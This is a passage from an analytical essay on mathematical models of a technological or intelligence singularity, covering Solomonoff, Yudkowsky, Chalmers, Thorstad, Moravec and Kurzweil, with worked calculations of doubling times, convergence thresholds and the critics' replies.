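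For any positive R, c becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this takes less than five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and between 21 and 22 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the event by only about 17 years, because falling prices soon make up for the smaller budget.

Like Yudkowsky, Solomonoff held constant the number of researcher-years needed to double x, but his researchers increase in number rather than speed. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth would cost $100 billion. After forty years of steady progress, that would fall to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and bring the "infinity point" in about 2036, if the software was ready. The software required a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could be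 anywhere from one to fifty years away.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, though he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely within those 11 years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. So far this had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

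### What happens if each doubling needs more work

If every doubling needs k times as much work as the one before, then doubling number n needs kⁿ times the original two years of work, counting the first doubling after computers take over as number 0. By then the designers run 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start, so the doubling takes 2(k/2)ⁿ calendar years. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that k is 1.

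| Work per doubling compared with the last (k) | Returns to research (r) | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Infinite |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | 67 years | Infinite |

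If k is below 2, the doublings add up to 4/(2 − k) years, so the singularity still occurs even if each doubling takes considerably more work than the last. When k is 1.5, for example, it arrives after eight years, compared with four years if the work stays constant. The wait becomes long when k is close to 2, reaching 40 years at 1.9 and 400 years at 1.99. When k is exactly 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years, as it did when humans designed the computers. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the designers keep getting faster.

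Later writers usually express this with r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles performance twice, so each doubling of performance requires multiplying cumulative effort by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. In general, this factor is 2^(1/r). The work needed for successive doublings grows by the same factor, so k = 2^(1/r). The total time is finite only if k is below 2, which means r must be above 1. Yudkowsky's k of 1 would require an infinite r, so he assumed much more than his conclusion needs.

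The same threshold applies to software that improves software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* stresses that such a loop needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities, since ordinary improvements that feed back into research may be enough. Whether they are depends on r for AI software, which researchers have to estimate from data.

### Better tools and more engineers

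Hanson responded to recursive Moore's law on 17 November 1996. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. William Kitchen, another member of the list, replied later that day. He dismissed Hanson's point about smartness because the scenario starts with computers that are already about as intelligent as people, and from there speed is enough. But he agreed that the two subjective years were a problem.

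Kitchen's reason was that computers already helped to design computers. Engineers used them to lay out circuits, simulate chips, check designs and manage large amounts of information. The number of designers had also grown considerably over the previous few decades. The familiar doubling time therefore reflected a growing workforce with ever better tools, rather than what unchanging minds can do. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve with a constant, though possibly shorter, doubling time.

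If the doubling time stays the same while the effective workforce grows, the work per doubling must be growing at the same rate as the workforce. Kitchen's steady curve corresponds to a k of 2. The past supports that figure only if the combined effect of better tools and extra engineers doubled every time computers did.

Yudkowsky returned to the question of tools years later, in the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they could use only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up with sealed computers from 2018, ten years in the future. He said he couldn't really know, since he didn't work at Intel, but guessed that a doubling might take 19 months with the old computers or 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about a hundred times as powerful. If this speeds up the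 engineers by only 6%, each doubling adds less than 1% to their output, so better tools can't have raised k much.

Hanson pointed out on 18 September 1998, during the debate on Vinge's essay, that more engineers could have done the same. The day before, he had said that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend "explosive growth", and had asked him for a concise theory and what evidence could support it. He now posted the passage from Yudkowsky's essay, calling it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument, and said it could be read in two ways.

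The pace of hardware progress does not seem to depend on the thinking done by all of humanity, because humanity grew enormously over a long period in which computer hardware did not improve at all. If the pace depends only on the thinking done in hardware research, doubling times should have shortened as more people entered the field. Hanson believed they had not, although he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have got far, or that twice as many researchers next year would make hardware improve twice as fast.

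Economists have since found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, according to a study cited in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The industry kept Moore's law going by doing correspondingly more research. With a doubling every two years, this gives a k of about 1.14. Hanson was therefore right that the work per doubling was not constant, which refutes Yudkowsky's premise. But this k is well below the threshold at which Yudkowsky's conclusion fails. If k stayed at 1.14, his sum would come to less than five years instead of four.

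That calculation treats an engineer who thinks twice as fast as equal to two engineers. This underestimates the fast engineer in one way, because he can build on earlier results, while two people working side by side may duplicate each other's efforts. Hanson's crowd in 1700 would have had this problem. But the calculation also overestimates the gain from faster thinking, because experiments take time however fast anyone thinks, as More had pointed out, and so does building a factory. Thorstad gives the general rule, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that if nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

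In Yudkowsky's case, this means that a doubling which now takes two years would never take less than about ten weeks. There would be no singularity, and growth would eventually become exponential. Computers would still become about 32 times as powerful every year, provided that the part nobody can speed up does not take longer with each doubling. That condition is doubtful, because Thorstad reports that new chip factories have come to cost billions of dollars.

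Eugene Leitl rejected the argument at an earlier step. On 18 November 1996, he denied that computer power doubled every two years. He argued that progress came in jumps, that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and that the existing approach was close to saturation. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a limit on how finely manufacturers can print circuits with light, and then a wait for nanotechnology. If Leitl was right, k is not constant. It may stay low for decades and then rise sharply when a technology reaches its limits, a possibility that Solomonoff had said could be dismissed only on faith.

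### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson within three hours. He said he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and conceded that it was not plausible as an actual scenario, because the infinite continuation of a fixed doubling time "is not justified", and neither is the assumption that artificial minds would have exactly human abilities. He called it a "least-case argument", since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence other than speed, all of which he expected to make the change more abrupt. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that positive feedback tends to push things to "unreasonable" extremes.

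A least case may omit only factors that would strengthen its conclusion, but Yudkowsky's scenario also omits two that would weaken it: the growing work per doubling and the parts of chip-making that faster thinking cannot speed up. Positive feedback does not settle the question by itself either, because ordinary exponential growth also contains it, as Finney pointed out. In the table, when k is 2 or 2.5, each generation of computers speeds up the design of the next, yet the doubling time stays constant or lengthens.

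Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, asked why the result should be explosive and not merely exponential. Answering him requires a reason to think that k is below 2, and Yudkowsky didn't offer one. A later essay, *Why AI may not foom*, argues that there is a decent chance a self-improving AI would grow only exponentially or more slowly. According to its summary, an AI with the combined ability of the world's AI researchers would improve at the rate they do, and might need decades to double its own intelligence. This is a sensible correction to the starting pace, but a slow start alone does not make growth exponential. If the first doubling takes 20 years instead of two, Yudkowsky's sum comes to 40 years instead of four. Growth would be exponential only if later doublings also needed enough extra work to cancel the gain in ability.

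Yudkowsky himself believed in the singularity, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Given hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a mind with superhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody could check this claim against a growth curve. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and said that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. He had returned to Good's idea of a machine that improves its own intelligence.

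### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers distinguished the "speed explosion" that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky described, in which machines of fixed intelligence get faster, from the "intelligence explosion" that Good described, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. Either could happen without the other, and Chalmers concentrated on the intelligence explosion. He thought that software was the main obstacle to human-level AI, and that extrapolating hardware was therefore a poor guide to when it would arrive.

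Chalmers's argument starts with a machine more intelligent than any human and adds a rule he calls the proportionality thesis. Under this rule, whenever designers become more intelligent, the intelligence they can build into a new machine rises at least in proportion. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. The rule only has to hold for one kind of machine that we can build, and for enough generations to get far beyond human level.

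The thesis specifies how much intelligence increases with each generation, but not how long a generation takes. If every generation takes two years, the 49 generations take 98 years, and intelligence grows by about 5% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers gets a singularity by adding the speed explosion. If each generation is also twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence rise beyond any limit. He accepts that physics rules out unlimited growth, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits.

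He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, even if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, as the doublings do in Yudkowsky's sum. Whether intelligence would keep growing or level off in this way depends on how fast the returns diminish, which nobody had measured for intelligence.

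Chalmers nevertheless found the proportionality thesis fairly plausible. If anything, he expected 10% gains to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He gave Alan Turing as an example. In his view, Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, but that small difference let him design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Chalmers also thought that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. If no explosion occurred, he thought the most likely reason would be that people or machines had chosen not to bring it about.

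The size of a gain in intelligence also depends on how we measure it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had already conceded this, and asked only for a measure that fits our intuitions well enough to make the conclusion interesting. Yudkowsky's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because computing speed has natural units, and if a speed becomes infinite after four years, so does its logarithm.

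### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He attacks the assumption that their intelligence would then grow explosively. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need very strong evidence, and Chalmers provides almost none.

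Turing is a single example from the very beginning of computing. Thorstad accepts that small gains in ability may bring large returns in a young field, while easy discoveries remain, but this doesn't show that they will continue to do so through many rounds of self-improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. The objection succeeds against the example, but the proportionality thesis remains an assumption that may or may not be true.

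Thorstad begins his positive case by observing that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves and would remain if machines did the research. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles.

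Research does get harder, but the computers doing it also get faster with each doubling. If each doubling needs 10% more work than the last, the twenty-first needs almost seven times as much work as the first, but by then the computers are about a million times as fast. Diminishing returns would therefore prevent an explosion only if the work required grew faster than the research effort. The drug figures are not enough to determine whether that is true for computers.

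A stronger objection is that more computing power may not bring proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. He cites research that found roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction from exponential increases in computing power. Felten made the same case with chess alone in the second of his posts for Princeton CITP. Programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Vinge had imagined this pattern in Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law.

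The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of nearly 2 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much chip or AI research a better machine gets done in a year, which the feedback loop depends on.

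Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author address this in *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics. They defend weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They consider the weak version almost as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, and much easier to support. For the strong version, they offer evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model. In the model, the exponent γ describes how the number of AI researchers grows with computing power. Its default value is 1, so doubling the computing power doubles the number of researchers it can run. This doesn't require a program to become more intelligent, because its owner can run more copies.

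A commenter on the paper doubted that copies add up like this. The commenter argued that identical AIs lack the different ideas, training and backgrounds that human colleagues bring, and that five copies of ChatGPT will not produce research ideas that are five times as good. Davidson's co-author answered with the example of a talented researcher called Ava. Copies of Ava could work on separate problems and retrain as engineers do, while a company that hires more humans has to settle for people less able than Ava. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help in proportion but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with Ava's blind spots everywhere. In 1985, Solomonoff had guessed the opposite, that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their knowledge in full detail, which human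 scientists cannot do.

The disagreement matters because γ changes the threshold for a finite sum. If doubling the computing power multiplies research output by 2^γ, then doubling number n takes 2(k/2^γ)ⁿ years, and the sum is finite only if r times γ is above 1. With a γ of one half, k has to be below 1.41 instead of 2. The chip industry's k of 1.14 would still give a finite sum unless γ were below about 0.2. At that value, doubling the computing power would add just 15% to the research done. Chip research also needs factories, so the real margin is smaller.

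Another response to the critics, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improving AI could change in ways that matter for safety within a short time. The table gives some idea of how large such a change could be. With a k of 1.5, ten doublings take seven and a half years and make computers about a thousand times as powerful, even if the process then stops.

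## Hans Moravec's equations of 1999

Yudkowsky added up a series of doublings, each faster than the last. The roboticist Hans Moravec replaced the series with equations in which research and computers speed each other up continuously. He then repeatedly weakened his main assumption to find out when the equations would stop producing a singularity, and they still produced one under much weaker assumptions than he had expected.

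### From steady progress to an infinite value

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) related the speed of computers, V, to "world knowledge", W. He assumed that equal additions to knowledge multiply speed by equal factors, so that V = exp(W), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power W. He reasoned that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better sorting algorithm may halve the computation a task needs, a new processor design may get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit may fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these three inventions would make computers eight times as effective, and ten such inventions would make them about a thousand times as effective.

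Moravec first supposed that a fixed number of people do all the research and work at a steady pace. Knowledge then grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1, in units that make every constant equal to 1. The solution is W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. Moravec thus derived the steady hardware curve from constant human effort, whereas Vinge had taken it from the historical record.

If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Since V = exp(W), the percentage growth rate of V equals dW/dt, which here is V, so dV/dt = V². The solution is ordinary hyperbolic growth, V = −1/t, with t negative before the singularity. Speed is 1 at t = −1, reaches 1,000 at t = −0.001, and becomes infinite at t = 0.

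Moravec considered a third case the most realistic, in which people keep working at their old pace and computers gradually overtake them. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V and V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). The table shows the results, assuming that computers would double in speed every two years if people worked alone.

| Years before the singularity | Share of research done by computers | Doubling time at the current rate |
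|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 24.0 months |
| 10 | 3% | 23.3 months |
| 4 | 25% | 18 months |
| 2 | 50% | 12 months |
| 1 | 71% | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 84% | 3.8 months |

Ten years before the singularity, the doubling time has shortened by less than a month, and almost anyone would mistake the curve for an exponential. When computers do half of the research, the singularity is two years away. Yudkowsky's sum gave four years from the same point, but his calculation assumes that computers speed up only once per generation and get no help from people.

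### Weakening the assumption

Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation. He therefore tried rules under which speed rises more slowly with knowledge.

A general test determines which of these rules produce a singularity. Suppose dW/dt = f(W), where f is always positive. Growing from W to W + dW takes time dW/f(W), so the time from a starting value W₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(W) from W₀ to infinity. If the integral converges, W becomes infinite after that time, and if it diverges, W stays finite at all times. This test is the continuous version of asking whether Yudkowsky's doubling times have a finite sum. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*,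 states it precisely and requires f to be smooth enough that each starting value gives only one solution.

If f(W) = Wᵃ and W starts at 1, the integral equals 1/(a − 1) when a > 1 and is infinite otherwise. The next table gives the results of the test for several rules. Each calculation starts when computers contribute as much research as people (V = 1) and assumes that computers do all the work from then on.

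| Speed as a function of knowledge | Growth of V when people work alone | Time to infinity when computers work alone |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | Constant doubling time | 1 |
| V = exp(√W) | Doubling time lengthens | 2 |
| V = exp(W^¼) | Doubling time lengthens | 24 |
| V = W² | As the square of time | 1 |
| V = W^1.1 | Slightly faster than linear | 10 |
| V = W | Linear | Never; growth is exponential |

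The unit of time is however long people need to add one unit of knowledge. That length of time may differ from row to row, so the table does not rank the rules by calendar date.

Moravec found that the singularity remained even with the fourth root of W, and that growth became merely exponential only at V = W. He had expected no singularity anywhere between V = W and V = W². V = W² would apply if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. If people still contribute, dW/dt = 1 + W², which has the solution W = tan(t) and reaches infinity at t = π/2.

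Computers match people's contribution at t = π/4, halfway to the singularity. Both this rule and V = exp(W) pass the test for a singularity, but they give very different dates. If knowledge started from nothing in 1945 and computers matched human researchers in 2030, this rule would put the singularity in 2115, while V = exp(W) would put it in 2032.

### An exponent nobody has measured

Moravec (2003) replaced the note with *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, in which he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n. A quantity that starts at 1 then follows the curve (n/(n − t))ⁿ and becomes infinite at t = n, so the singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

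With an exponent of 1.01, the singularity comes at t = 100. By t = 10, a plain exponential with the same initial growth rate has risen about 22,000-fold, or a little over 14 doublings, and the hyperbolic curve is less than one doubling ahead. If the first doublings take about two years each, t = 10 comes after about 29 years, and the singularity is still about 260 years away. Someone who had data for those 29 years but didn't know the initial growth rate exactly could not tell the curves apart.

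Uncertainty about the exponent makes the date even harder to forecast. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same power law to AI systems that do AI research, using an exponent of 1.39 for illustration. They show that if the exponent could be arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time can be infinite even when a singularity is certain. For an exponent a, the wait is 1/(a − 1) units of time. If all exponents between 1 and 2 are equally likely, the median wait is two units, but the waits for exponents just above 1 are so long that the average is infinite.

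Exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly 1, which can look like an unlikely coincidence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replies that it looks this way only when we consider just powers. Other kinds of feedback, such as W log W, give growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

Moravec's assumption of constant human effort conflicts with the finding in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) that the number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold. This counts against V = exp(W), under which steady work brings steady doublings. If W measures all the research done so far, such a rise over about 21 doublings fits something closer to V = W⁵, which is still far above Moravec's boundary at V = W. His conclusion can therefore hold without his premise, provided that computers can take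 over the research and the same relation continues.

### Friction, missing factors and delays

Hal Finney, who had recently posted similar mathematics to the Extropians list, objected to Moravec's version in November 1999. He argued that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste part of their effort.

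Some gains can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from AI training data collected from the web.

The friction needed to prevent a singularity depends on the rule. Under V = W², there is no singularity if doubling the computing power raises the rate of research by 41% or less. Under V = exp(W), any fixed percentage increase, however small, still produces a singularity, because the integral converges when the rate of research grows as any positive power of V. Finney's objection is therefore strong against the weaker rules, which Moravec found more believable.

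Hanson thought that Moravec and Finney were reinventing fifty years of research on economic growth. He argued that anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and that the best guide is which equations have explained actual growth so far. Economists usually assume diminishing returns to each factor of production, such as capital, population or technology, but possibly increasing returns to all of them together.

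In Hanson's formula, the growth of output is a product of factors, each raised to a power below 1. Suppose there are three factors, each with an exponent of 0.4. Doubling one of them raises growth by 32%, while doubling all three multiplies it by 2.3. If two factors expand in proportion to output and human labour stays fixed, the combined exponent is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential. If machines replace the labour and also expand in proportion to output, the combined exponent is 1.2, and the formula gives a singularity.

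Hanson's formula improves on Moravec's model by separating the factors that speed up computers, which Moravec combines into one quantity called knowledge. A better algorithm cannot replace a missing factory, and a factor that lags behind the others can bring the combined exponent below 1. The exponents in Hanson's formula also represent quantities that economists can try to measure, although past data cannot establish how well machines will substitute for researchers.

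Moravec's equations also assume that new knowledge makes computers faster immediately. If it takes at least a year to turn knowledge into working machines, this year's research runs on machines designed with last year's knowledge. That knowledge was finite, so this year's research can add only a finite amount. The same is true of every later year, so no singularity occurs. Li and colleagues prove this for power-law growth, which a fixed delay turns into double-exponential growth. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop between knowledge and computers the "generation time", and argues that growth can become infinite only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

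The delay needs a minimum length to have this effect. In one of Ichida's examples, growth depends on past values, with gradually less weight on older ones. Because some of the feedback is immediate, the quantity can still become infinite. Computer hardware seems closer to the case with a minimum delay, since someone has to manufacture each new chip before it can be used for research.

### Can a model with an infinity be useful?

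Ray Kurzweil derived the same power-law singularities in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), but found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required that in a plausible model, knowledge neither become infinite at a finite future date nor start from zero at a finite past date. Among power laws, exponents above 1 fail the first condition and exponents below 1 fail the second, which leaves only an exponent of 1, or exponential growth.

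Sandberg accepts that such a model may break down later and judges it mainly by how well it fits the past and present. Moravec's tangent curve, for example, is valid only over a limited range. Just after t = π/2, it gives an enormous negative amount of knowledge, which makes it unusable there but is no reason to distrust it at t = 1.

A hyperbolic model can break down before the singularity and still describe most of the growth correctly. Suppose V = −1/t describes computers until they are a million times as fast as they were at t = −1, and then a physical limit stops them. The formula would hold for all but the last millionth of the time from t = −1 to the singularity at t = 0. Ord makes the same general point, that such a model may apply for only a short time but cover many orders of magnitude in capability. A limit that slowed progress earlier would make the model less useful, and the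 equations don't contain information about where the limits are.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, also read an infinite value as a sign of a coming change. They think hyperbolic growth deserves attention because it fits real data. In related work, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six long records of information storage, transmission and computing speed, and rejected a plain exponential for all of them. Nagy and colleagues report that a hyperbola usually fitted these records better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

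These fits support faster-than-exponential growth, but they are weak evidence for Moravec's mechanism. In his third case, computers do only 3% of the research ten years before the singularity, so earlier data provide almost no evidence about what happens when computers do most of it. Growth in the number of human researchers could also have made the historical curves bend upwards. Sandberg's standard of judging a model by its fit is sensible, but it cannot yet confirm the part of Moravec's model that produces the infinity.

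### Computing power for a human brain

The equations contain no calendar dates because Moravec placed the singularity at t = 0. But *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) had forecast when cheap computers would be powerful enough to match a person. Moravec based the estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so the same work takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

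Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction.

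The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the target, 100 million MIPS. But Moravec thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he asked when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. He expected this in the 2020s, and wrote that home computers would reach the target before 2030.

Moravec (1998) writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, which left a gap of about a millionfold, or twenty doublings. One doubling a year would close this gap in 2017, and one every 18 months would close it in 2027. Those machines cost somewhat more than $1,000, which adds a year or two. The forecast thus allowed for some slowdown from the yearly doubling that Moravec reported for the late 1990s, although he thought progress might speed up further.

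That yearly doubling fits poorly with his equations. Moravec reported that the doubling time had been two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months by the late 1990s. In the first table, a doubling time of 12 months means that computers do half of the research and the singularity is two years away, which would have put it around 2000. Human effort had not been constant even in Moravec's own history, which mentions fiercer competition, automated design and an industry that had grown into one of the largest on earth.

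Commentators also questioned the estimate for the brain. In a published exchange with Moravec, Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. (He wrote that it would raise the estimate, apparently by mistake.) His second method, counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec defended brain volume as a better measure than neuron count, because evolution can use one large neuron in place of two small ones. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes about 20 years to grow from Sandberg's lowest figure to his highest.

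In the same exchange, Hanson's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) questioned whether faster computers were what AI needed. Researchers in many fields thought that their programs lacked knowledge, which faster hardware would not necessarily supply. If speed were the only limit, he argued, it would make sense to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

Moravec worked out an example in which 1,000 researchers would have adequate hardware in year 20, while ten researchers who spent the same sum on computers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that the ten could carry out enough trial and error by then. The same doubt applies to the equation he wrote a year later, dW/dt = V, in which computing speed alone determines how fast knowledge grows.

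Finney complained that Moravec's forecast had slipped by ten to thirty years in about a decade. Moravec had predicted in his 1988 book that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and that a $1,000 machine would follow by 2030. By 1999, he expected human-level machines by 2040.

The comparison is partly unfair because the earlier dates were for hardware and the later one was for intelligence. The date for a $1,000 machine had stayed at about 2030 even though the target had risen tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, which raised the estimate from 10 trillion to 100 trillion operations a second. He added that computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster than he expected.

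## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec reported that the doubling time of computers had shrunk from two years to one, much earlier than his equations could explain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treated this shrinking as a regular pattern. In his law of accelerating returns, a technology's growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year, which produces double exponential growth. Kurzweil applied the law to biological evolution and to technology in general, so it doesn't depend on machines taking over research.

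### The law in 1999, 2001 and 2005

Kurzweil recalls in the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* that he developed the law from data on information technologies he gathered in the 1990s. He presented it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as part of his broader "Law of Time and Chaos". According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he expected chips to reach the limits of silicon in about 2020 and another technology to take over "without missing a beat". Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, was especially startled by the book's idea that the speed of change depends only on a relationship between order and chaos, not on any particular material or invention. Rothstein left open whether anyone could formalize this idea.

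*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) states the law in a form that does not depend on the broader law. Its main steps are as follows.

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress increases exponentially. Engineers, for example, design new computers on existing ones.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, therefore also increase exponentially.
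3. As the process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.
4. Each particular method, or "paradigm", grows until it exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then replaces it, and exponential growth continues.

For the fifteenth anniversary of the 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) published a web page, *celebrating*, that reprints a longer version from the time of the book. This version explains the fourth step by saying that each paradigm follows an S-curve. As a paradigm matures, research money moves to possible successors, and by the time it levels off, one of them is usually in use in some niche. Around 1960, for instance, engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, but transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

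In the first step, building on earlier results gives exponential growth only if each gain adds to the next in exact proportion, as Finney had pointed out. The law doesn't explain why evolution should meet that condition. The third step has more specific evidence. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a semi-logarithmic chart, and the line curved upwards rather than staying straight. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

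### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and the tenth at 1,024 times. The ten multipliers add up to 2,046, and multiplying that by ten years per decade gives 20,460 years.

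The same method reproduces his other figures. The first two decades bring 20 and 40 years of progress and half of the third brings another 40, so the first hundred years of progress take 25 calendar years, as he wrote. Counting back from 2000, the decades of the twentieth century bring 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, for a total of about 20 years. Kurzweil gave this total as 25 in 2001 and as 20 in the later version. The twenty-first century gets about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth because ten doublings equal a factor of 1,024.

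This method applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total for the century is about 14,800 years of progress, but the choice of doubling time affects the total far more.

| Time for the rate of progress to double | Years of progress in the century, counted in steps | Counted smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.5 million | 7.6 million |
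| 10 years | 20,460 | 14,800 |
| 20 years | 1,240 | 890 |
| 50 years | 300 | 220 |
| Never | 100 | 100 |

If the rate of progress doubles every 20 years instead of every ten, the predicted progress falls by 94%. Relying on the figure of 20,000 therefore requires good evidence for the ten-year doubling, which is hard to get because progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil took the ten-year figure from the "paradigm shift rate", meaning how quickly new technologies arrive and spread. He contrasted the printing press, which took about a century to spread, with mobile phones and the web, which took a few years. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil derived the ten-year doubling from a chart of historical milestones, and critics disputed how he had plotted it.

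Kurzweil also wrote that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would make the doubling time shorter than a decade later in the century. The figure of 20,000 excludes this speedup because it is based on a constant doubling time for the rate of progress. Accumulated progress in that calculation therefore follows a simple exponential.
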